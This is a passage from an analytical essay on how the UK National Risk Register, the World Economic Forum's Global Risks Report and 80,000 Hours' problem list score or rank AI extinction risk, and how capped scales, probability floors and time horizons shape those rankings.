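False information comes last throughout partly because it is assumed never to lead to extinction. If 1 in 500 of its catastrophes did, for example by starting a war that nobody survived, its expected loss with $10^{16}$ future lives would be 2.56 trillion, more than D's. That share seems much too high, but the idea isn't absurd. One expert, writing about loss of consensus reality, thought that shared facts help societies coordinate to prevent "species-level catastrophes". Once future lives dominate the calculation, the order of D and I depends almost entirely on the probability that each leads to extinction. The survey gives the probability that each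 causes a catastrophe, but not the share of those catastrophes that would lead to extinction.

Adding up the rescored risks would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and a total could count the same extinction several times.

### A national risk register

Governments have used capped scales for longer than AI researchers have, and for a different purpose. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the register scores 87 risks and eight linked scenarios from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, and places them on a grid.

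"Moderate" impact, the middle of five levels, covers up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The guide describes the highest level, "catastrophic", as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs, without giving a number. A pandemic in which half the population falls ill scores 5 for impact, the highest score, so extinction could not score higher.

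The lowest likelihood score, 1, covers anything below 0.2%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for malicious acts. A risk of 1 in 600 therefore scores the same as a risk of 1 in 6 million. If we spread the tournament forecasts evenly up to 2100, the five-year risk of extinction by AI is about 0.02% for the median superforecaster and 0.19% for the median AI specialist. Both would score 1, although the specialists' figure is about eight times higher. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over its decade, would score at least 4, putting extinction alongside the pandemic among the register's worst risks.

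The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition explains that the top class of likelihood begins at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. A certain harm would therefore score the same as one with a 30% probability. The grid can't fully reflect either the certainty of fraud or the scale of extinction.

Extinction may not appear on the register's grid, because the government describes each risk by its reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". The register can therefore include a severe pandemic but leave out one that kills everyone.

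An earlier version of the assessment also had a probability floor. To be included, a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Deliberate attacks could instead be included on credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above the floor, while the public's answer of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is below it.

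That floor is harder to justify for extinction than for a local emergency. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance that 8 billion people die is an expected loss of 80,000 lives a year. But the register covers only harm to the UK and its interests, and the same chance that everyone in the country dies is an expected loss of about 700 lives a year.

The grid mostly leaves out AI itself. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The register covers how AI could make sudden events worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier. A sudden loss of control over an AI system doesn't fit clearly into either the chronic risks or the sudden events.

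A register of emergencies like this one can reasonably leave out extinction. It helps emergency services, businesses and charities prepare for disruption, and the government keeps stockpiles and response teams for the consequences that many disasters share, but these would be no use if everyone were dead. Because the register leaves out extinction, nobody should use it to decide how much a country ought to spend on preventing extinction.

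### The World Economic Forum's list

Company directors and officials are probably more likely to see the lists in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which rank risks by severity over two years and over ten. They come from a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts on 33 risks. A single entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is broad enough to include anything from faulty software to extinction.

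The AI entry ranks 30th over two years but fifth over ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). No other risk on the list rises as far. Such a large change from a longer horizon suggests that the five-year limit in the Delphi study could also have a large effect on its results.

Extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, changes to the Earth's systems and misinformation are the four risks ranked above AI in the ten-year list. The positions don't show how far apart the risks are. Respondents might think the worst effects of AI are only slightly less severe than those of misinformation, or they might have had ordinary effects of AI in mind. The lists rank severity, not probability multiplied by loss, so they don't show how respondents would rank the risks by expected value.

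### A ranking without a top level

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and attaches great importance to future generations, ranks AI much higher. Its list, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), puts power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), risks from AI have been at the top since 2016. In June 2025, the organisation merged its separate categories into a more unified ranking and added more AI-related problems.

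Power-seeking AI is close to the category that missed the top five in the Delphi study, so the two rankings differ most on the hazard people usually mean by extinction from AI. Astronomical stakes may explain part of this, but the rankings also use different criteria. The Delphi study ranked risks by size alone, whereas 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve most there (Todd, *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*).

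Neglect could explain much of the difference. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned and under control, and tens on each of many other risks. An extra researcher may matter more in a field that small than in one with many thousands of staff, even if both problems are equally large. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and so gives no weight to $10^{16}$ future lives, could therefore still rank power-seeking AI first.

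In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated work on risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The Delphi scale runs from 1 to 5, so no risk can score more than five times as high as another. 80,000 Hours based its rating on its own assumptions, and it published a quiz in which readers could change them and see the order change.

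Both rankings place concentration of power high, second on 80,000 Hours' list and fourth for severity in the Delphi study. The Delphi experts ranked it fourth using a scale that covers only the next five years and on which permanent dictatorship counts as no worse than losing $100 billion.
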